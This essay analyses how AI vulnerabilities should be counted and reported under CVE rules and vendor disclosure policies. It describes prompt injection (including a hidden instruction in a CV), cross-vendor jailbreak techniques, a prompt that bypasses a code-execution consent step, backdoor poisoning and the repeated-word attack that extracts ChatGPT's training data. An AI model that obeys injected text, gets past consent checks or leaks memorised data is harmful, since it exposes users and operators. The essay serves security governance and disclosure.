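# Defining the reportable unit of an AI vulnerability

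## What does a vulnerability report name, and why is that unclear for AI?

In a vulnerability report, someone who has found a security problem in a product describes it to whoever can repair it. The product's maker checks the report, repairs the problem, warns customers and sometimes pays the finder, and a public catalogue may give the problem a number. Each step depends on deciding what the report covers, including where the problem begins and ends. The reportable unit is what one report, identifier or reward covers. Long practice has settled most of these questions for ordinary software, but they are still open for AI systems. A person who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon may have found one sentence that happens to work, a method for writing thousands of such sentences, or a property of the model that its developer does not know how to change.

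### An ordinary bug, from mistake to repair

Take an online shop with a search box. The shop's program pastes whatever a visitor types into a command in SQL, the language in which programs query databases. A visitor who types "shoes" gets a list of shoes. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does, and the database may return every customer's address. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* breaks the sequence into steps: the code reads the input, checks it incorrectly for dangerous characters, inserts it into a query and sends the query to the database server, which processes it. (MITRE is a US non-profit; CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a public list of types of mistake.)

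The *weakness* is the general mistake of letting outside text into a command without making it safe, and many products share it. The *vulnerability* is the instance of that mistake in this shop's search page. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) count an instance as a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read data, alter data or stop the service. The *exploit* is the fragment of SQL that the attacker types. Many fragments would work, and nobody counts them separately.

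The *fix* is a change to the code. Programmers can write the query with a fixed slot for the visitor's text (a "parameterised query"), so that the database engine never interprets that text as an instruction. David C explained this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. This one repair defeats every exploit of the bug. Counting ordinary bugs is manageable mainly because everything a single repair fixes can be treated as one bug.

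AI products contain bugs of this kind too. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, lists a SQL injection in llama_index, a toolkit for building applications on language models, under an ordinary CVE identifier, CVE-2024-12911. Using AI to find bugs in ordinary code can greatly increase how many are disclosed, but it doesn't change where each bug begins and ends. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, in which the AI developer Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Those firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access.

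### What the identifier, the embargo and the reward are for

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Authorised organisations, often the vendors themselves, assign each vulnerability a CVE ID. The ID lets several parties share information about a vulnerability "knowing they are referring to the same thing", according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. CVE IDs are also meant to tie vulnerabilities to specific versions of code, according to NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database. A bank, for example, can then check whether it runs an affected version.

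In coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells the vendor about the vulnerability, the vendor gets an embargo period to prepare a fix, and the two agree on a publication date. The CVE Program lists these as common elements of disclosure policies but imposes no policy of its own. The arrangement works best when there is one identifiable vendor and one identifiable fix.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. The practice is patchier among AI companies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 40% offered bounties, about 16% ran a formal programme without payment, and 36% had no public channel for reports. When a vendor pays per report, the definition of a single report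 affects the total payment, so the finder earns more by splitting a discovery into several reports and the vendor spends less by merging them.

### Models, agents and the ways people attack them

A language model is a program that takes a text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text, and repeats. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, so there is usually no line of code that explains a given answer. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and this refusal is a learned tendency like the rest of the model's behaviour. In a finished product, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one continuous text, called the prompt. David C stresses that the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data in that text, and only ever predicts the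 next token.

An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools. When the model's output requests an action, such as opening a file, sending an email or running code, the program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. When an agent goes wrong, it acts with whatever permissions its operator gave it, where a chatbot would only produce bad text. According to David C, in the worst case an attacker can do anything they could do with direct access to the same tools.

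A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who bypasses the developer's policy. In a prompt injection, the model reads text containing instructions and follows them against the intent of its operator or user. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the application, for instance to make a shop's assistant ignore the shop's rules. It is indirect when a third party puts them in content that the system will read later. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening system approves it. The victim is the recruiter, who has done nothing unusual.

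People use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. Simon Willison, the developer who popularised the name "prompt injection", complained in March 2024 that others used it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). He defines prompt injection as requiring an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, instead treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as McHugh (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, has separate entries for direct injection, indirect injection and "misuse violations", according to the OECD's summary.

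The labels affect who gets paid. Piao and colleagues found that prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 vendor policies that mentioned it, while jailbreaks were in scope in 3 of 11. These numbers are small, but the gap is wide enough that the vendor's choice of label should matter to a finder.

### Five things a report could name

The narrowest candidate is the prompt, the exact text that worked. The finder already has it, and McHugh, who works for the AI security company Preamble, observes that people still mostly document these attacks as verbatim strings. But many wordings lead to the same result, and David C considers the possible rephrasings of an attack infinite. A prompt corresponds to the SQL fragment in the shop example, the one part of that example that ordinary practice never counts as a vulnerability.

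A technique is a method an attacker can reuse to write many prompts, such as wrapping a forbidden request in a particular kind of fiction. MITRE's nearest term is "attack pattern", the common approach to exploiting a weakness, and its glossary distinguishes this from a vulnerability. A technique can also work on more than one company's AI services. The Hacker News (2025) reported on two that could bypass the protections of services from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

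An attack class is a family of techniques that exploit the same general weakness. Vulnerability databases already record classes separately from individual vulnerabilities. In the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, 29 separate vulnerability records point to the single CWE entry for prompt injection. Reporting only the class to a vendor would be about as uninformative as reporting that SQL injection exists, because neither report identifies a flaw in the vendor's product.

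The finder may also have found a model property, which is a behaviour that results from how the model was trained rather than from a mistake in code. The usual example is memorising passages of training data. NVIDIA holds that such statistical behaviours are not vulnerabilities under the CVE definition and that application designers must work around them. NVIDIA has an interest in this position because it supplies models to those designers, but the position may still be correct.

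Finally, the defect may lie in the product around the model, such as in a permission check, a filter or the code that runs the tools. A record in the GCVE database, published in August 2026, describes such a defect in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. Before version 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a human consents to running code, which might let a remote attacker run arbitrary Python on the agent's machine. Much like an entry for a SQL bug, the record gives an identifier (CVE-2026-78379), the affected versions and a remedy, which is to upgrade.

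These candidates overlap. An attack on the Amazon tool would use a particular prompt, which would be an instance of a technique in the class of prompt injection, and would depend on the model's readiness to act on text it should have ignored. Only the defect in the tool ends at a particular version number. Piao and colleagues describe a view on which these distinctions shouldn't matter, because there is a vulnerability if a command leaks sensitive data, whether the command was SQL or English. That seems right as a test of whether a vulnerability exists, but it doesn't settle how many there are.

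### Who needs which unit

Finders want to be credited and paid, and they want to file only once. Their evidence usually consists of prompts. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations for *FLARE-AI* and found that reporters wanted short, simple forms while recipients wanted detail. Researchers with an attack that affected several developers asked where to send it, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form.

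A vendor needs something that an engineer can reproduce and a team can take responsibility for. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Microsoft's statement, from a transparency report, that outside reports meeting its triage bar go to the appropriate product team. "The model misbehaves" is too coarse to reproduce or to assign to a team. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the route of access (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the location, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name. So a vendor's natural unit is a technique against a particular product or, better still, a defect in that product.

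Defenders, who run the product in places such as hospitals and banks, want to know whether they are exposed and what to do. If there is a patch, a version number is enough. If there is no patch, they have to recognise the attack when it returns in new words. McHugh argues that they should label attacks by intent, meaning the tool the attacker wants to reach and the effect the attacker wants, and ignore the wording. Knowing the technique is valuable to defenders, while a single prompt is nearly useless to them.

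A vulnerability database needs entries that do not overlap. The CVE Program's main test for separating two vulnerabilities is whether someone can fix one without fixing the other. This test is easy to apply to a search page but hard to apply to a model.

Regulators care more about events. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as one of the first rules to mandate incident reports. An incident is an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy, and one technique may lead to many incidents or none. Partly because these needs differ, Longpre and colleagues build their own form around the "flaw", a broader notion that also covers safety problems without an attacker.

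### Forty prompts

Suppose a researcher writes 40 prompts that get chatbots to give forbidden answers. She builds them from 3 techniques, all in one attack class, and every prompt works on 5 models from 4 vendors. Suppose also that somebody pays a flat $1,000 for each reportable unit.

| Unit | Count | Reward | The matter closes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 40 | $40,000 | each of the 40 texts stops working |
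| Technique, per vendor | 12 | $12,000 | that vendor has stopped that technique |
| Model (its susceptibility as one property) | 5 | $5,000 | that model resists all three techniques |
| Technique | 3 | $3,000 | all four vendors have stopped it |
| Attack class | 1 | $1,000 | no technique of the class works any more |

Counting each prompt as a separate vulnerability rewards the researcher, who could write 400 within a week, for producing more prompts. A vendor could also close all 40 items by blocking those exact texts, and a forty-first prompt would still get through.

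With 12 units (3 techniques times 4 vendors), every item has one owner, who can close it without waiting for anybody else. Cullen used this layout in a note for the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that relays reports between finders and vendors. The note numbered two jailbreaks 667211.1 and 667211.2 and gave each vendor's status for each one. It listed the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first and "unknown" for the second. DeepSeek said it had looked at the report and considered it a traditional jailbreak rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability". The layout therefore establishes which vendor must respond to each item, but the vendor can still deny that the item is a vulnerability. The count is 12 only if the vendor with two models can protect both with one repair. If each model needs its own retraining, the count is 15.

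Counting five units makes sense if retraining is the only repair. But under this count, a second and third technique against the same model earn nothing, so the researcher has no reason to look for them or report them. A model that now resists two of the three techniques still counts as unrepaired.

Counting three items, one for each of the researcher's ideas, may be the fairest way to measure her work. But no single vendor owns any of the three, so it is unclear who should pay, and each item stays open until all four vendors have acted.

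Counting the whole class as one vulnerability is worse for nearly everyone. The next researcher to report a technique from that class, the fourth, would be told it was a duplicate. And if the class resembles prompt injection, which David C thinks may never be fully mitigated, the item might never close.

The table has no row for a defect in the surrounding product because nothing described so far shows that one exists. Suppose one of the four vendors runs a filter in front of its models, and a coding error switches the filter off for long inputs. Also suppose all 40 prompts are long, and the filter would otherwise have caught every one. That vendor then has one ordinary bug that one patch can fix, and the 40 prompts are 40 exploits of it. The researcher, working from outside, sees the same 40 successes with or without the bug.

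## How do the CVE rules count AI vulnerabilities?

The CVE Program has a written procedure for deciding how many identifiers a finding gets, and the researcher's 40 prompts are a fair test of it. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that assigns CVE IDs within a stated scope, first decides whether a vulnerability exists and then how many IDs to assign. Version 4.2.0 of the program's rules took effect on 25 August 2026. None of the listed changes is specific to AI, but one, on evading detection, matters a good deal for chatbots.

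The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an ID, and that CNA is often the product's own vendor. So an AI company that is a CNA usually decides first whether its own chatbot has a vulnerability. Most of the rules it applies are recommendations that leave room for judgment.

### Does a forbidden answer harm security?

Under rule 4.1.2, a CNA should not count behaviour that has no security impact. The CVE Program gives examples of impact: an attacker gains access, a target becomes less available, or someone violates a security policy in another way. The SQL injection in the online shop clearly has a security impact, because the visitor can read customers' addresses. The impact of the 40 prompts is harder to judge. The user got an answer that the vendor wanted to withhold, but she has not read anyone else's data or changed anything, and the chatbot still runs.

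Jailbreaks may count as vulnerabilities because the CVE Program's definition also covers conditions that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A vendor that publishes a list of forbidden uses and trains its model to refuse them arguably has such a policy. However, the Program limits its catalogue to technical cybersecurity problems, and a ban on weapon recipes protects people outside the system, not the system itself. The narrower reading, which excludes such bans, seems more natural, since otherwise any content rule could become a security policy, but the text does not rule out the wider one. A jailbreak that makes an agent forward its user's email to a stranger is much easier to count, because it exposes the user's private data.

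If a vendor determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree (rule 4.1.1). No equivalent rule covers a vendor's determination that its product does not have one.

### Is a refusal a kind of detection?

Until August 2026, the CVE Program advised CNAs not to count detection bypasses unless, for example, the product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and fails. The researcher would have had to look for such a claim in each vendor's documentation. A promise that the chatbot declines to help with weapons would probably not have qualified, because weapons are a subject, not a pattern. If her prompts were spelled backwards, a promise that a filter catches such requests would have been enough.

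The current wording, in rule 4.1.6, no longer mentions the vendor's claims. The CVE Program advises CNAs not to count the ability to get past "inherently imperfect" detection or exploit mitigation as a vulnerability. Exceptions include a detection or mitigation technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and a specific vulnerability in its implementation. Any filter that judges free text is imperfect, so the rule weighs against counting the 40 prompts. The researcher could argue that the filters are fundamentally ineffective, because her three techniques work on all five models. A vendor could reply that its filter stops nearly everyone who asks plainly. They could both be right, and the rule sets no threshold for deciding between them.

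The broken filter is more likely to qualify because its coding error is a specific mistake in an implementation, which is close to what the new exception covers. But the exception requires a "Vulnerability" in the implementation, so a strict CNA could go back to rule 4.1.2 and ask what security impact a missing content filter has.

It is also unclear whether the rule applies to trained refusals. A trained refusal doesn't need a separate detection step, so a CNA could reasonably treat it as detection, exploit mitigation or neither.

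### What would it mean to fix one jailbreak alone?

Once a CNA accepts that a vulnerability exists, it should assign different IDs to vulnerabilities that can be fixed separately, which rules 4.1.9 and 4.2.11 call "Independently Fixable". The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed this test as a replacement for counting by vulnerability type. All three techniques in the running example belong to one attack class, so counting by type would presumably have favoured a single ID for each product.

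If the online shop's login page has the same mistake as its search page, a programmer can repair one and leave the other broken, so there are two vulnerabilities. Conditions that depend on each other count as one vulnerability (rule 4.1.10). The CVE Program gives the example of a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory) that occurs only when a number has grown too large for its slot. Similarly, if a jailbreak works only when a fictional story is combined with a very long input, the two together would be one vulnerability.

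For a trained model, the count depends on which repair the CNA considers. Blocking each of the 40 texts would give 40 vulnerabilities, although that only stops individual exploits. A filter that recognises one technique is a more serious repair, and the vendor can deploy it without addressing the other two techniques, so this gives three vulnerabilities. If only a new kind of model would resist the whole class, there is one vulnerability.

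Retraining is the most awkward case. If the vendor adds examples of one technique to the training data, the new model may resist all three techniques, only that one, or only prompts very similar to the examples. The vendor has to test the new model to find out which. Whether two jailbreaks are independently fixable is therefore partly an experimental result, which could change with different training data. A CNA can't determine it by inspecting the model, the way it could by reading the shop's code.

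The CVE Program recommends assigning IDs whether or not a fix is available (rule 4.2.7), so a CNA can't avoid the problem by pointing out that no fix exists. The program also leaves the interpretation of "Independently Fixable" to each CNA's judgment. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software around the Erlang programming language, interprets the term as requiring a change in the affected product itself. Under that interpretation, a shop that rents its chatbot's model from a vendor could not treat the model's weakness as its own fixable flaw, though the shop's code around the model could still contain one.

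When a CNA is uncertain whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign a single ID (rule 4.2.12). This rule would probably determine how most jailbreak reports are counted. Under it, the three techniques against one model would share one ID.

The count can still grow after a fix. If the fix is incomplete, a CNA may treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability, and it may assign a new ID or keep using the old one (rule 4.2.8). This choice matters little for a search page, but it could matter more than any other rule for a model, because new wordings often get past a fix. A vendor that retrains a model four times and leaves a gap each time could publish one ID or five and comply with the rules either way.

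### Five models and four vendors

Products that are vulnerable because they share vulnerable code must share one ID (rule 4.2.13). If they do not share that code, or if the CNA is uncertain, they should get different IDs. The four vendors trained their models separately, so the 40 prompts lead to at least four IDs.

A vendor with two models may need one ID or two. It might have made the second model by training the first one further, so most of their weights, the numbers set by training, are nearly the same. It is unclear whether weights are "code". The CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules* allowed IDs for "any code-based entity" and included file formats and data encodings, so the term was already broad. If weights qualify, every company that runs a copy of an openly released model would share an ID with its developer.

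Uncertainty therefore leads to fewer IDs within a product and more IDs across products. In the running example, a CNA that is unsure about everything would merge the three techniques and separate the five models, giving five IDs. Counting by model property also gives five, but the CNA can reach that number without deciding that susceptibility to jailbreaks is a model property.

Rule 4.2.14 covers products that depend on another product's functionality or specification. Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework helper on one vendor's model, and the prompts work there too. If there is a secure way to use the model, each application that fails to use it gets its own ID; otherwise, a single ID covers all of them. If the CNA is unsure, each known vulnerable application should get its own ID. The rule works well for an ordinary library, whose documentation usually explains safe use. For a language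 model, whether a secure way exists is close to the main question in dispute, and the answer could determine whether there is one ID or several hundred.

The four vendors' models may all fail for the same underlying reason, but rule 4.2.14 would not obviously merge these failures, because none of the vendors uses another's product.

### When a CNA cannot decide

If a CNA still cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should lean towards assigning an ID so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue (rule 4.4.3). It must not base the decision solely on the type of technology, and artificial intelligence is one of the listed examples (rule 4.2.3). As written, these rules imply that an unclear jailbreak report should usually get an ID.

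The CVE Program is more cautious when it expects many reports. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets AI companies assign CVE IDs to bugs that their models find in other people's software. They must not assign an ID if the bug is reachable only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful real-world security relevance. The pilot doesn't cover jailbreaks, but a researcher who can generate hundreds of prompts in a week creates a similar volume problem.

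The preference for assignment also has limited effect because it applies only when a CNA is undecided, and a vendor with a written policy on jailbreaks has already decided.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic apply the rules

In its November 2025 CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and policy bypasses, although it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities". It asks people to report them through other channels. OpenAI generally assigns IDs to vulnerabilities in software that it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve, but not to server-side issues. A vulnerability must also be exploitable and important to get an ID, and misconfigurations do not qualify.

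If OpenAI were the vendor and ran the broken filter on its own servers, the coding error would probably get no CVE ID. A similar error in an OpenAI program on a customer's laptop might get one. So the policy excludes some ordinary bugs as well as jailbreaks.

The exclusion of jailbreaks is easier to defend under the CVE rules than the exclusion of server-side issues. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks because of their effect, which is unwanted content, so it can rely on the requirement of security impact. Excluding server-side issues comes closer to a decision based on technology, and the CVE Program names cloud services next to AI in rule 4.2.3. The Program also has a tag for records about products that exist only as hosted services. But OpenAI excludes these issues only "generally", and it has a reasonable argument that doesn't depend on technology. The Program particularly recommends IDs when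 a vulnerability could cause significant harm or when other parties need to act, and customers usually have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its own server. The argument is weaker for a server-side bug that may already have exposed customers' data, because those customers have a risk to assess.

Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. Its scope covers the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). "Services" could include a hosted chatbot, but OpenAI's CNA scope also covers its services, so the scope alone is little guide to which vulnerabilities Anthropic will give CVE IDs.

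Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* dates from February 2025, well before the company became a CNA, and does not mention CVE IDs. It covers ordinary bugs such as SQL injection and excludes adversarial testing of models and "content issues with model prompts and responses". Anthropic asks people to send jailbreaks to a separate address. It also asks for one vulnerability per report but does not define what counts as one. Its bug bounty for infrastructure and code also excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. If Anthropic continues this practice as a CNA, the 40 prompts would get no IDs from either company.

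The researcher's recourse depends on whether she has published her finding. If it is private and the vendor determines that there is no vulnerability, she has to use the CVE Program's dispute process. If it is public and the vendor has documented in advance that it will not assign an ID, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must make its own determination. A published exclusion of jailbreaks seems to count as such advance notice, though a Root might disagree. This gives her a reason to publish early if she wants an outside ruling, even when the vendor would prefer a private report.

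A dispute doesn't always end with a single answer. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, a record of a command injection in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, is labeled "Disputed", although command injection is one of the most familiar kinds of bug. When the CVE Board (2025), which governs the CVE Program, discussed permanently disputed records in October 2025, some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives make the final decision. Others preferred to leave both views on the record and let users decide.

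### The AI Working Group's playbook

At the same meeting, the CVE AI Working Group presented a draft playbook to clarify when a problem in an AI system should get a CVE ID. The draft is for organisations that release products with AI in them. It covers prompt injection and model deserialisation bugs, where a program loading a model file unintentionally runs code hidden in it. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. CVE Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. The playbook does not seem to have been published since.

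According to Keller in *No CVE, no problem?*, one of the group's early conclusions is that a prompt injection should generally get no ID if it is essentially a detection bypass, but can get one if it produces a classic security weakness, such as exposure of personal data. Keller is a product manager at the security company Zafran, so this is a second-hand account, but the distinction fits the CVE rules well. It is based on the attack's result rather than its wording, and it allows rules 4.1.2 and 4.1.6 to be applied together. Under this approach, the 40 prompts would get no IDs, but the same techniques might get them if used to extract a customer's records.

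Practice can be far from this conclusion. Keller also describes seven issues in ChatGPT that might leak personal data, and counts them among the cases that typically get no CVE ID because they concern the system's behaviour and not a discrete defect that someone can patch. Under the working group's test, though, exposure of personal data is the kind of result that can qualify. Even if everyone accepted that test, OpenAI's general practice on server-side issues could explain why such cases get no IDs.

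The CVE rules also let a CNA count a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to become malicious (rule 4.1.8). NVIDIA generally argues against CVE IDs for models but accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may warrant one. The 40 prompts involve no such tampering.

### What the existing records contain

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) uses a system of several AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories. One part of the system proposes a category for a record, and another checks the proposal. "Non-AI" records are unrelated to AI. "AI Supply Chain" records describe traditional vulnerabilities in the software used to build and run AI. "Adversarial AI" records describe attacks on the AI itself, which the system matches to NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

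About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Supply-chain records made up 1.05% of the total (about 1,340) and adversarial records 0.52% (about 670). So about two-thirds of the AI-related records concern traditional bugs, which the counting rules handle fairly easily. Maugeri also found that disclosures with adversarial implications had increased since 2024 and that some categories in NIST's taxonomy were underrepresented.

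Even a low error rate could greatly distort the adversarial figure, because the category is so small. If the system misclassified 0.5% of all 128,000 records as adversarial, that would be 640 records, nearly as many as the category contains. Maugeri recommends using more capable language models and adding sources such as the full text of advisories, since a short CVE description often leaves out information a classifier would need.

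Even a perfect classifier could count only what CNAs chose to record. OpenAI generally gives no IDs to server-side issues and excludes jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that works on a chatbot with millions of users may not appear in the data, while a minor bug in a downloadable toolkit does. The 0.52% therefore measures how often adversarial attacks led to a CVE record, and it could stay low even if such attacks became much more common.

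## Can a model itself have a vulnerability?

About two-thirds of the AI-related CVE records that Maugeri counted concern ordinary software. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argues that nearly all AI-related CVE records should. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* treats a model as a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework, such as TensorFlow, loads it. On this view, exploitable mistakes are in the framework or in the applications developers build on it, so a CVE ID should name one of those.

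### NVIDIA's two questions

NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether an issue in a model should get a CVE ID. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended inference (turning an input into an output) in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the issue is unique to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Any model that strangers can query without limit is open to the same known attacks, so an ID would only record that the attacks exist.

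NVIDIA supports this with an analogy to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker cannot see a database's contents but can query it through a flawed application and reconstruct the data one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault for letting the attacker query it. In the analogy, the model corresponds to the database.

The analogy fits some attacks well, but it fits leaks of training data poorly. A shop that uses a database knows what it has stored there and has a safe way to write its queries. A company that builds on somebody else's model has usually never seen the training data, so it can't write a filter that reliably recognises a leaked passage. It can limit and monitor queries, as NVIDIA recommends, but a single answer may contain a person's phone number. NVIDIA also recommends differential privacy, which it describes as a measure for the system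 around the model. But differential privacy is usually applied during training, when the developer adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the weights. A company that receives the finished weights can't do this.

It is also hard to say that inference has failed, because a model always computes its output from its weights. This causes trouble for NVIDIA's one exception, deliberate poisoning, because a poisoned model also applies its parameters as trained. The attacker adds malicious examples to the training data, and the finished model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. NVIDIA justifies the exception by calling the poisoned weights "a discrete, trackable artifact". The difference is that the poisoned file has a backdoor that other files don't, and a user can remove the problem by replacing the file.

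That reasoning doesn't require an attacker. If training without tampering leaves a comparable defect in one version of a model but not in the next, an ID would help users in the same way. NVIDIA could reply that a backdoor at least departs from what the developer meant to build, but a chatbot that recites strangers' email addresses does too.

### Downloadable models, and models that differ

Advice to put controls in the application assumes that an application exists. Many developers deliver a model by publishing its weights, and anyone who downloads them can query the model without restriction. A hospital that wants to know whether its downloaded model leaks private text can look it up only by the model's name and version.

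Looking them up could be useful if models differ enough. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) had a range of models generate a billion tokens each and counted the distinct 50-token passages that matched existing web text. They found about 1.3 million for Mistral 7B and about 100,000 for Falcon 7B, which is similar in size and accuracy. The web text may have resembled Mistral's training data more closely, but the researchers doubted that this could explain a tenfold gap. Models trained for longer generally memorised more.

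All the models studied showed memorisation, but the amount varied widely. I don't think this variation justifies an ID by NVIDIA's standard, because nobody has agreed on a level of memorisation above which a model is defective.

 

Giving Mistral 7B an ID on these grounds would be more like rating it than reporting a bug. An ID is easier to justify when one model does something that others don't.

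### A flaw in an algorithm

Before NVIDIA made its argument, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had tried recording a flaw at an even more general level than the model. In March 2020, Householder, Spring and colleagues there published VU#425163, a note about classifiers trained by gradient descent. This is the standard way to train a neural network, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors. The note warned that an attacker who can influence the input to such a classifier can make it give a wrong label by changing the input only slightly. In one demonstration, stickers on a closed road made a Tesla change lanes.

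The advisory named the algorithm as what was affected. It listed no vendors, and none were notified, because it was generic. Every component of its severity score was left blank, which produced a base score of 0. It reported no known solution that was specific and practical, but recommended training on manipulated examples, testing against known attacks and protecting the classifier with other layers of defence.

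A buyer can do little with this note, since vendors rarely disclose which algorithms they use. It is a fair example of the records NVIDIA objects to, which restate a class of attacks. The note is more useful to people building classifiers, who can learn from it that some proposed defences, such as obscuring the gradient, fail against an attacker who knows about them.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, three of whom had also written the note, then asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020) what would happen if the flaw got a CVE ID. They concluded that it seemed to deserve one under the CVE rules of the time. All affected products would share a single ID, because nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent. There was a precedent in CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in MD5, an algorithm for computing short fingerprints of files.

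MD5, however, has a published standard and a body responsible for it, while no organisation is responsible for gradient descent. Several of the authors and their fellow analysts at CERT/CC therefore preferred to call the flaw a weakness, suitable for an entry in CWE. They also pointed out that attackers can't reach the inputs of some models, and that many organisations have to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, although this flaw had no patch to install. The severity score was also a problem, because worst-case reasoning gave the flaw 10.0, the maximum, but the published note listed 0. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring system was at fault, and they made no final recommendation on the CVE ID.

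### A flaw in one trained model

They found it easier to imagine an ID for a particular trained model. A model has a version and can stay in use for years, so they considered it fairly clearly a product. Their example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides the wearer from two widely available models that detect people in images. A record about those two models could include much more specific advice than VU#425163. A site that relies on one of them could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, since a pattern that works in infrared is harder to make.

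Assigning CVE IDs to trained models would have drawbacks. As of 2020, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every release would come with open CVE IDs. Researchers might become less willing to share their models, and somebody would have to track all the retrained copies. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred new IDs a year, but that was before developers began publishing language models in large numbers.

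Apple may already have recorded a vulnerability in a model itself. CVE-2019-8760 concerns Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face, and Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave no details, so the exact flaw is unclear. The case is still awkward for NVIDIA's position because Apple apparently repaired the model. NVIDIA could reply that the affected product was Apple's software, which happened to contain a model. The difference hardly matters to customers, who need to install the update either way.

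CVE-2019-20634 also names a product, but its remedy is less clear. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the affected product as Proofpoint Email Protection, a mail filter, through 8 September 2019. The filter wrote its scores into email headers. An attacker who collected enough scores could train a copy of the filter's model and study it to write malicious emails that the real filter would rate favourably.

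A company could check from this record whether it used the product. Automated matching would be harder, because the vendor, product and version fields in MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* all read "n/a", and only the free-text description names Proofpoint. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives a product range and a low severity score of 3.7. Customers had to look for a remedy in Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634*, which offered mitigations they could apply themselves. Proofpoint also explained that the research concerned one spam engine, which customers commonly used with another scoring service.

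This record supports both sides. The application exposed scores in the headers, which NVIDIA would call a fault in how it handles its outputs. But the attacker wanted to find inputs that the model misclassifies, and the model would still misclassify them if Proofpoint hid the scores.

### Extracting training data from ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues reported ChatGPT's memorisation of training data, a property of the model itself, through the ordinary disclosure process. They call a passage *extractably memorised* if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model reproduce the passage word for word. Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, the researchers compared ChatGPT's outputs with nine terabytes of text from four public datasets. They counted an output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. They chose that length after checking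 news articles written after the datasets were collected, where they found no chance overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubling that number.

When the researchers prompted ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) with random snippets of web text, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to copied passages. They then had it repeat a single word many times. After a while, it often stopped repeating the word and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data. The researchers suspect that long repetition acts like the marker that separates documents during training, after which a model starts afresh.

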